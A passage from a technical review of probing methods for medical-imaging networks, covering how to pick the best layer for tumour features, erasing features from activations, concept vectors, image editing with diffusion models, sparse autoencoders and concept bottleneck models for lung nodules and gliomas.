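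For linear regression, usable information is proportional to R², so an R² curve for tumour diameter also shows usable information, apart from estimation error. Xu and colleagues show that the bound on this error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as many patients.

Description-length probing also measures how hard the probe has to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version, this works as follows:

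1. The sender transmits the first small batch of labels without any compression.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger batch. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

A layer's code is short if a probe can learn the label from few examples. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for parts of speech, its first and second trained layers had almost the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%, but their online codes were 96,000 and 115,000 bits long. The first layer's code was also shorter in the "variational" version, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, at 85,000 bits compared with 103,000.

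Code length could help to separate layers with similar AUCs for a tumour feature, but Voita and Titov had about 950,000 labelled words. With a few hundred patients, the code length may depend heavily on which patients come first, so researchers should average it over many random orders. A shorter code would still show only that a probe can extract the feature more easily from that layer, not that the network first computed it there.

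### The best layer in two glioma studies

Two studies of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, show how hard it can be to identify the best layer. The task in both was to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in an IDH gene, which affects prognosis and treatment. Mutation status is a genetic label rather than a rule about size or shape, but the statistical problem is the same.

Yuan, Siakallis and colleagues (2024), in *Structural- and DTI- MRI enable automated prediction of IDH Mutation Status*, studied 206 patients, 146 with an IDH mutation and 60 without. They passed MRI maps of water diffusion in the tumour through a pretrained VGG16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers. They computed six statistics for each feature map, such as the mean and standard deviation, and trained a nonlinear classifier on them.

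Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning based Radiomics (DLR) and its usage in noninvasive IDH1 prediction*, compared the layers of a CNN they had trained to outline gliomas. They used a linear classifier on longer summaries of the feature maps from 119 patients, 89 with an IDH1 mutation and 30 without. The table gives the AUCs.

| Layer | Yuan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
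| Radiomics features of the input | 0.813 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 0.832 | 0.617 |
| Convolution 2 | 0.825 | 0.711 |
| Convolution 3 | 0.833 | 0.886 |
| Convolution 4 | 0.835 | 0.873 |
| Convolution 5 | 0.801 | 0.900 |
| Convolution 6 | – | 0.916 |
| Fully connected 7 | – | 0.861 |
| Fully connected 8 | – | 0.752 |

In the first study, layer 4 has the highest AUC, but it leads layer 3 by only 0.002. The 206 patients form 146 × 60 = 8,760 pairs of one tumour with the mutation and one without, so this lead corresponds to about 18 pairs. Each tumour without the mutation belongs to 146 pairs, so ranking one patient differently could reverse the order of the two layers.

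The Hanley–McNeil formula, which needs only the AUC and the size of each group, gives a standard error of about 0.03 for each of these scores. Because all layers use the same patients, part of the error cancels when comparing them. If *s* is the standard error of each AUC and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is:

*s*√(2(1 − *r*))

With *s* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.019, so a difference must exceed about 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the differences in the first study is that large. Even the gap of 0.022 between layer 4 and the ordinary radiomics features would be significant only if *r* were above about 0.93.

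Yuan and colleagues call the drop at layer 5 significant and use only the first four layers in their final model, but they report no confidence interval or significance test for it. The drop may well be real. Layers 1 to 4 differ so little that their errors are probably highly correlated, which would make the 0.034 gap more convincing. Specificity also fell from 57% at layer 4 to 36% at layer 5, while sensitivity stayed at 91%.

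Even a real drop might come from the classifier overfitting to longer vectors. With six statistics and two diffusion maps, it receives 768 numbers from VGG16's first convolution, which has 64 feature maps, and 3,072 from the fifth, which has 256. Each fold has only about 165 training patients. The table also covers fewer than half of VGG16's convolutional layers, so it cannot show which layer scores best across the whole network.

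The rise is much clearer in the second study. The standard error is about 0.057 at the first layer and 0.025 at the sixth, so the gain of 0.30 is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, even if the errors are uncorrelated. The jump from layer 2 to layer 3 is about three times its standard error. But layer 6 leads layer 5 by only 0.015, which is too little to distinguish from noise unless the errors are very highly correlated. The data therefore support a steep rise up to layer 3 and a plateau from there to layer 6, but not a peak at layer 6.

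These calculations do not account for bias from feature selection. Li and colleagues used t-tests to select features before testing the classifier on one left-out patient at a time. If the t-tests included the left-out patient, the AUCs are too high. The last convolutional layer produced 16,384 features per patient, and about 800 of them would pass a t-test at the 5% level by chance even if none were related to the mutation.

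Li and colleagues conclude that the results demonstrate the importance of a deeper network. However, they compared layers within one network, and a network with only three convolutional layers might have learned different features. The two studies also report different AUCs for the first layer, 0.832 and 0.617. Because they used different scans, patients, networks, summaries and classifiers, we can't tell from this difference which kind of network makes the mutation easier to predict from its early layers.

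### What shifts the peak

Wider layers have an advantage because they give a linear probe more activations to combine. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) proves that larger layers are more likely to make classes linearly separable. Giving every probe the same number of inputs does not fully solve this. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random activations from each layer of Inception v3, which was a quarter of the smallest layer they mention but only 0.2% of one with 426,320 activations. They acknowledged that this gave some layers an "unfair advantage" and found no simple fair solution.

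Layers of equal width can also differ in intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways their activations vary between images. A layer might output 2,048 numbers that vary in only about 20 independent ways. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, estimated intrinsic dimension layer by layer in six CNN designs, each trained on seven medical and four non-medical datasets. It typically rose and then fell, peaking on average 35% of the way through the network for medical images and 57% for the others.

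They suggest that medical diagnosis needs less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier. But the averages combine very different results. The peak was at 23% for breast MRI, 65% for knee X-rays and 40% for brain tumours, the same as for ImageNet.

Past this peak, a network may compress variation it doesn't need for diagnosis, possibly including tumour size. A probe then needs larger weights to detect the small differences that remain. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reading Between the Layers* that such weights can amplify noise, and a penalty on large weights would also discourage the probe from using them. Size could therefore become harder to decode even if the network still encodes it. However, a high intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a good probe score, because the extra variation may be unrelated to the tumour.

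Batra and colleagues also measured how much pooling affects which layer scores best, using 25 text models and 13 datasets. The best layer was in the early part of the network in 61% of runs when they averaged all the tokens, and in the late part in 67% of runs when they used the CLS token. These figures may not hold for images.

Image quality can also change which layer scores best. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. The best layer tended to be earlier when the corruption was worse. A size probe might therefore score best at an earlier layer on images from a noisier scanner, even with the same diagnostic network.

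Residual connections make it particularly hard to tell where a feature comes from, because they can carry it forward unchanged. If block 3 computes tumour width and blocks 4 to 8 only remove distracting variation, the probe may still score best at block 8. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the internal features that contributed to probe scores in two language models. They found a shared core of features that appeared early and persisted through the network. They based their analysis of single layers on the steepest rise in the probe's output instead of the peak. The steepest rise is a better place to start looking for the relevant computation, but it only marks where the probe's access to the feature improves fastest.

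### Reporting a range of layers

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the peak's location by bootstrapping the whole curve and recording which layer scores highest in each draw. If layer 8 scores highest in 45% of draws, layer 7 in 30% and layer 9 in 20%, the data support a peak somewhere in layers 7 to 9 rather than at layer 8 specifically. The same draws give paired intervals for the difference in score between any two layers.

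In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports the range of layers whose scores are within one standard deviation of the best. For one label, with 153 examples, this range covered nearly the whole network, so Kazei does not interpret the depth of the best-scoring layer. Choosing the layer on validation patients does not remove this uncertainty, because other layers may be equally good.

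A wide range can mean that the feature is equally accessible in many layers, or that there are too few patients to tell the layers apart. The width of the paired intervals helps to distinguish the two. If the interval for the difference in AUC between layers 5 and 10 runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the layers are practically equal, but if it runs from −0.10 to 0.10, it is unclear whether either is better.

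Bootstrapping the test patients does not capture variation from training. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across ten probes trained under the same settings averaged 0.02 and reached 0.09 in some cases. Differences of 0.01 between layers would mean little in that study. A convex probe gives the same result each time on the same data, but researchers can refit it on different samples of the training patients to measure this variation.

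Claims about CNNs or transformers in general also require retraining the diagnostic network. If probe scores for five copies with different random starting weights peak at layers 6, 8, 8, 9 and 11, a one-layer difference between a single CNN and a single transformer is not evidence about their architectures. A claim about one network already in clinical use does not require retraining, and its uncertainty comes from the patients and the probe.

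A single best layer is sometimes not a useful summary. *DDxBasis* (2026) compared the best layer, chosen on validation data, with a method that adds up the class scores from 12 layers of a frozen network. The combined method was better by up to 6.1 percentage points on medical images and tied in only one comparison. If several layers are about equally good, researchers should also calculate sensitivity scores for all of them, because Nicolson and colleagues found that concept vectors from neighbouring layers can be inconsistent even when their probes are equally accurate.

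## Does the diagnosis depend on the feature the probe finds?

To find out whether a network's diagnosis depends on a tumour's size, researchers have to change the size information and see whether the diagnosis changes. The weakest test is to calculate the effect of a tiny change to the activations, a stronger one is to erase size from a layer, and the strongest is to change the size of the tumour in the image. Most of the evidence on how erasure works and how it fails comes from language models.

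### Encoded but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained only on the past tense, and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses.

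Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Ravichander and colleagues also inserted a meaningless letter into half of the training strings at random, and probes could still identify which strings contained it. Smaller networks encoded the letter less clearly but did the main task just as well.

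A diagnostic network that starts from ImageNet weights also inherits features it may not need. Researchers could run the same control on tumours by training one network only on masses of 19–21 mm, where size can hardly help, and another on masses of all sizes, then probing both for size across the full range. If the probes did equally well, their scores would not be evidence that either network's diagnosis depends on size.

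In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words, to measure directly how much the model used them. A linear probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this property left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, was 92% accurate, and erasing that property cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure harmed word prediction, although six are too few to estimate a correlation well.

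### Used but missed by the probe

A model may use a feature that a linear probe cannot find. Elazar and colleagues also write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information, but this holds only for a perfect probe. Suppose one activation is 1 if the left edge of a mass has spikes, another is 1 if the right edge does, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe for "spikes on one side only" scores no better than guessing, because no weighted sum separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The next layer can easily compute the absolute difference between the two activations, and the diagnosis may depend heavily on it.

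A weak probe score is a poor reason to discard a network. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* found low probe scores for its pretrained encoder, concluded that much of the encoder's value emerges only with fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it. But fine-tuning can also create new features, so its success does not prove that the frozen encoder already contained the relevant features.

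### Sensitivity scores

The simplest test is the sensitivity score for size, the rate at which the malignancy score changes along the concept vector. If this rate is consistently positive, and higher than for vectors trained on shuffled labels, the later layers respond to small movements along the vector.

This is weak evidence about size, partly because it describes the effect of only small steps. If a malignancy score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a diameter of 20 mm and is flat elsewhere, the sensitivity is close to zero for tumours of 10 mm and 40 mm, even though size determines the score. Researchers can also take larger steps, which is called steering. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, acknowledges that decoding a finding does not show that the model uses it, and adds a steering test for this reason. But a large step can produce activations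 that no real image would, and the network's response to those may be poor evidence of how it handles real images.

The direction itself is also uncertain. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of computing directions for three kinds of failure in a medical language model. The two methods classified the failures with similar accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%), but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.23–0.54. Classification accuracy therefore does not establish which direction to steer the model along.

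The vector also depends on the images researchers choose for comparison. Suppose a layer has one activation for size and one for irregularity, and the malignancy score rises only with size. The irregular masses have average activations of 3 for size and 2 for irregularity. To get a vector for "irregular", the researchers subtract the average activations for a set of smooth masses.

| Smooth masses used for comparison | Their average | Vector for "irregular" | Effect on malignancy score | TCAV score |
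|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | Raises it | 1 |
| Same size | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | None | 0 |
| Larger | (5, 0) | (−2, 2) | Lowers it | 0 |

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, exploited this freedom in an adversarial attack that can push a TCAV score towards 0 or 1 without changing the network. The attack picks a sign for each class of images and searches for a vector that gives as many sensitivities as possible the opposite sign. They demonstrated it on a ResNet-18 that classified small everyday photographs, not medical images.

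The attack is a worst case because it alters the vector directly. An attacker who could choose only the comparison images would still have to find a set that produces such a vector. But researchers could also get misleading scores by accident, as the table shows. They can guard against this by publishing their comparison images and repeating the analysis with several sets.

Computing the vector another way may not help. Schnoor and colleagues prove that with equal numbers of concept and comparison images, two recent methods give vectors that differ only in length. Ridge regression with a very strong penalty gives nearly the same direction, so agreement between these methods is not independent confirmation.

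### Erasing the feature from a layer

Erasure removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the feature. The method that Elazar and colleagues used, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), would work like this for tumour size:

1. Fit a linear probe for size and take its concept vector *u*.
2. Remove that direction from every activation *a*, replacing it with *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
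4. Run the rest of the network on the erased activations and measure how much the malignancy scores and their AUC change.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions instead.

If erasing size from the activations harms the diagnosis much more than erasing random directions does, the later layers used something in the erased part. This comparison is essential because removing enough directions of any kind will eventually ruin a diagnosis.

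Many studies remove only one direction, which *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows is not enough. Jiang studied small networks that had to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. A new probe fitted to the altered activations was as accurate as the original, so the information was still there, and the small drop was not evidence that the networks did not use it. When Jiang removed many directions, nine of ten combinations of task and network lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 4%.

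Jiang also found information that a probe could decode but the network apparently did not use. In one training run, removing 23 directions reduced the probe to chance without affecting the network's performance. In pretrained language models, the layer where the probe scored highest was not the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. In one 12-layer model that tracked nested brackets, the probe scored highest at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. A probe's best layer is therefore not a reliable guide to where an intervention will have the most effect.

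### Erasing too much

Removing many directions creates a different problem, because it can also erase other features. In the earlier example, one of the layer's activations equals size plus brightness and the other equals brightness alone. The best probe for size has weights (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves both activations equal to brightness plus half the size. If size and brightness are independent and have equal variance, a new probe can still predict size with an R² of 0.2. Removing the new probe's direction as well sets both activations to zero, which erases brightness too. A diagnosis that depended only on brightness would then change, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it depended on size.

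Size changes the activations along the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction erases size in one step and leaves brightness in the second activation. Mean projection applies this idea to categories by removing the differences between their average activations. A related method, LEACE, also guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the category, while changing the activations as little as possible.

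*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the three methods on BERT. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy after erasing each word's grammatical role in the sentence. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing grammatical role | Accuracy after erasing random directions |
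|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Erasing grammatical roles with INLP did enormous damage, but erasing random directions did even more, so the result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. With the other two methods, erasing random directions made almost no difference, so the smaller drop from erasing grammatical roles is much better evidence.

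The number of directions INLP needs does not measure how widely a network encodes a feature either. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewriting the same information in different coordinates can change the number from one to two. In the example, INLP would need one direction instead of two if the layer had separate activations for size and brightness, although the layer would contain the same information.

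Even a precise method for removing one feature may erase related features. Suppose the concept vectors for size and irregularity are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a tumour has the activation (2, 1). Its score is 2 on both vectors. Removing the irregularity direction changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the size score from 2 to 0.8. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) derives the smallest change that sets one score to zero and keeps the others fixed. In this example, the change produces the activation (2, −1.5), which has a size score of 2 and an irregularity score of 0. This method protects size only as well as the size vector represents it, and it doesn't protect features that have no vector.

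Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the network the true labels for the erased feature. For a tumour network, this would mean adding the measured diameter to the erased activations and retraining the final layers. If performance recovers, losing the diameter is enough to explain the damage. Retraining may improve performance by itself, so the original network should also get the same extra input and training for comparison.

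The network may still use the feature even if erasing it has no effect on the diagnosis. All three methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may reconstruct the feature from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6–13 percentage points less accurate than usual.

### An erasure test on chest CT

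Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, tried a simpler kind of erasure on Pillar-0, a foundation model for chest CT. The model summarises each scan in 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, they picked the ten channels that best separated scans with the finding from scans without it. Probes on these ten had an average AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.793 for probes on all the channels. For lung nodules, the ten channels did clearly better, with an AUC of 0.734 compared with 0.683.

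They then set a finding's ten channels to zero. According to the abstract, the finding's score "collapses", but its AUC fell by only 0.006 on average. The AUCs for other findings fell by 0.00003, so the effect was specific but very small. The small drop suggests that the remaining channels contain nearly the same information, although the researchers conclude that the ten channels are necessary for recognising the finding.

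The test also measured the probe's score rather than a diagnosis made by the model, and it included no comparison with ten random channels. It is therefore better evidence of how Pillar-0 stores findings than of what any diagnosis depends on.

### Editing the tumour in the image

Editing the tumour in the image tests the whole network without relying on a probe or a choice of layer. To test size, researchers could enlarge a 12 mm mass to 24 mm while keeping its outline, brightness and position the same, then compare the malignancy scores. They also need a control edit that removes the mass and redraws it at its original size, because the network may respond to traces of editing. If enlarging the mass raises the score by 0.25 and the control edit raises it by 0.04, about 0.21 is due to the change in size.

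Researchers can also combine editing with erasure to test the feature the probe found. If the same enlargement raises the score by only 0.05 after they erase size from layer 8, most of the enlargement's effect probably passes through the erased part of that layer.

However, it is difficult to change one property without changing others. A mass twice as wide covers four times the area and hides more of the surrounding tissue. Stretching it also coarsens its texture. Shape is even harder to change alone, because adding spikes to the outline changes the mass's area unless the researchers shrink the centre to compensate.

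Most recent editing tools use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Mediffusion* (2024) added noise to chest X-rays and removed it again while guiding the result towards the opposite label. Removing nodules lowered a separate classifier's average nodule score from 0.70 to 0.33, and adding them raised it from 0.40 to 0.74. The scores for other findings also shifted, by 0.06 and 0.13, so the edits changed more than the nodules. Because the edits added or removed whole nodules, they cannot separate the effect of size from that of shape.

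Newer tools give more control. *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) generates solid, part-solid and ground-glass nodules in three size ranges from 6 to 30 mm, which is close to what a size test needs. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) restricts changes to part of the image. Of 2,400 requested edits, 93.5% passed its combined validity test, although all the X-rays came from one collection.

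Edit quality may depend on lesion size. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a model replaced lesions with healthy-looking tissue, and the results were worse for larger lesions. If large edits leave more visible traces, a network that responds to those traces will appear to respond to size. The researchers did not compare a classifier's predictions on matched pairs of original and edited images because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned. Their caution seems reasonable when edit quality varies with the property being tested, but excessive when the edits pass a control test.

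### Sparse autoencoders

All of these tests start with a feature that someone has already named, but sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any one image, and reconstructs the original activation from that list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one often represents something recognisable. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the images that activate them most.

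In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. The best reconstructions had an R² of 0.94 for BiomedParse and 0.84 for DINOv3.

Ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC for recognising anatomy and 82.4% of DINOv3's. BiomedParse's full activations had an AUC of 0.907, so 87.8% of that is about 0.80. These percentages overstate how well the features do, because even guessing (an AUC of 0.5) would count as 55%. Still, an untrained network reached only 0.61–0.65, although its activations were sometimes almost as easy to reconstruct, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the features mean anything.

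A language model that can read images wrote descriptions for 250 features from each network. A separate copy of the model then tried to pick the right description for each feature from five candidates. It succeeded for 170 of DINOv3's features and 141 of BiomedParse's, compared with the 50 expected from guessing. The descriptions covered the type of scan, its orientation, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. The image collection excluded disease, so the study could not show whether features for tumour size or shape emerge.

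Wesp and colleagues also did not intervene on the features. Earlier work on chest X-rays did, turning features for a pacemaker or an enlarged heart on and off and using a diffusion model to generate the resulting images. The pacemaker or enlarged heart appeared or disappeared as expected. This is good evidence of what the features represent, but it is not good evidence that a diagnosis depends on them.

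To test whether the diagnosis depends on a feature, researchers would switch the feature off, reconstruct the activation and run the rest of the diagnostic network. They should compare the result with that from a reconstruction that keeps the feature, not from the original activation, because reconstruction alone can change the diagnosis. A reconstruction with an R² of 0.94 leaves out 6% of the variation, which could include most of the signal from a small lesion.

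### How much of a diagnosis expert rules account for

Concept bottleneck models instead build the diagnosis from named features. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) did this for lung nodules with two frozen foundation models, CT-FM and FMCIB. Linear probes predicted the eight LIDC-IDRI attributes from each model's activations. A simple classifier then predicted malignancy from the eight predictions and the nodule's measured size. For comparison, "black-box" probes predicted malignancy directly from the activations.

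They tested all of these on 581 nodules from the collection used for training and on 2,487 from another hospital. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM, eight concepts and size | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| FMCIB, eight concepts and size | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM, black-box probe | Below the concept model | 0.60 |
| FMCIB, black-box probe | Below the concept model | 0.67 |

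The concept models beat the black-box probes, especially at the other hospital, but their advantage may come from the nodule's size, which they received as an extra input and the black-box probes did not. Size alone did as well as size and eight concepts together. Tushar and colleagues recognise that size accounts for most of the performance and plan to test black-box probes that also receive it.

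The concepts were also hard to predict. The highest cross-validated R² was 0.24, for FMCIB's predictions of subtlety (how hard a nodule is to see). For spiculation, R² was 0.17 with FMCIB and 0.08 with CT-FM, and for sphericity it was near zero with both. The "sphericity" score in these models therefore hardly measures sphericity. Better measurements might contribute more to the diagnosis, so the results do not show that shape is irrelevant to malignancy.

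The final step of a concept model is easy to test. Raising the lobulation value from the 10th to the 90th percentile increased the predicted risk by 0.04 with CT-FM and 0.07 with FMCIB. These increases show how the value affects the classifier's prediction, but they reflect the effect of lobulation itself only to the extent that the value measures lobulation accurately.

In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) compared three foundation models with 105 radiomics measurements of shape, brightness and texture. They trained many combinations of features, classifiers and masks on 338 patients with lung cancer. They tested each combination on 84 more patients from the same collection and on 211 from another, and scored it by the lower of the two AUCs.

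Radiomics had the highest median score for tumour stage, as expected, since stage depends largely on size. It also did best at identifying large tumours, but that comparison was partly circular because the labels and the radiomics measurements came from the same masks. Radiomics had the highest median for two-year survival too, though the best foundation models did about as well as the best radiomics models. Only 63 patients in the second collection had survival data.

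Foundation models did better at distinguishing squamous cell carcinoma from other types of lung cancer, although even the best combination scored only 0.632. Including the whole lung instead of only the tumour helped slightly on this task. Neukirch and colleagues point out that squamous tumours tend to grow near the centre of the lung and can cause part of it to collapse, whereas adenocarcinomas tend to grow near the edge. Rules about a tumour's size and outline omit its location and its effects on the surrounding lung, both of which a network can use if it is given the whole scan.

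Researchers can estimate how much of a network's diagnosis the rules account for by trying to predict its malignancy scores from the rule-based measurements. If diameter, circularity and margin sharpness predict the scores of unseen patients with an R² of 0.6, the remaining 40% of the variation comes from other features or from combinations that the regression missed. This is more direct than comparing accuracy because it tests whether the rules reproduce the network's output, including its mistakes. It is still a correlation, so the network may be using something else that varies with the measurements.

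A rule-based model can match a network's accuracy without working in the same way. Two models that each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly can disagree on as many as 20 of them. Even if they agreed on all 100, one could be using the tumour's size and the other its irregularity, as long as every large tumour in the test set was irregular and every small one was smooth. Their predictions would differ for a large, smooth tumour or a small, irregular one. If a test set contains too few of these tumours, researchers can try to create examples by editing images.
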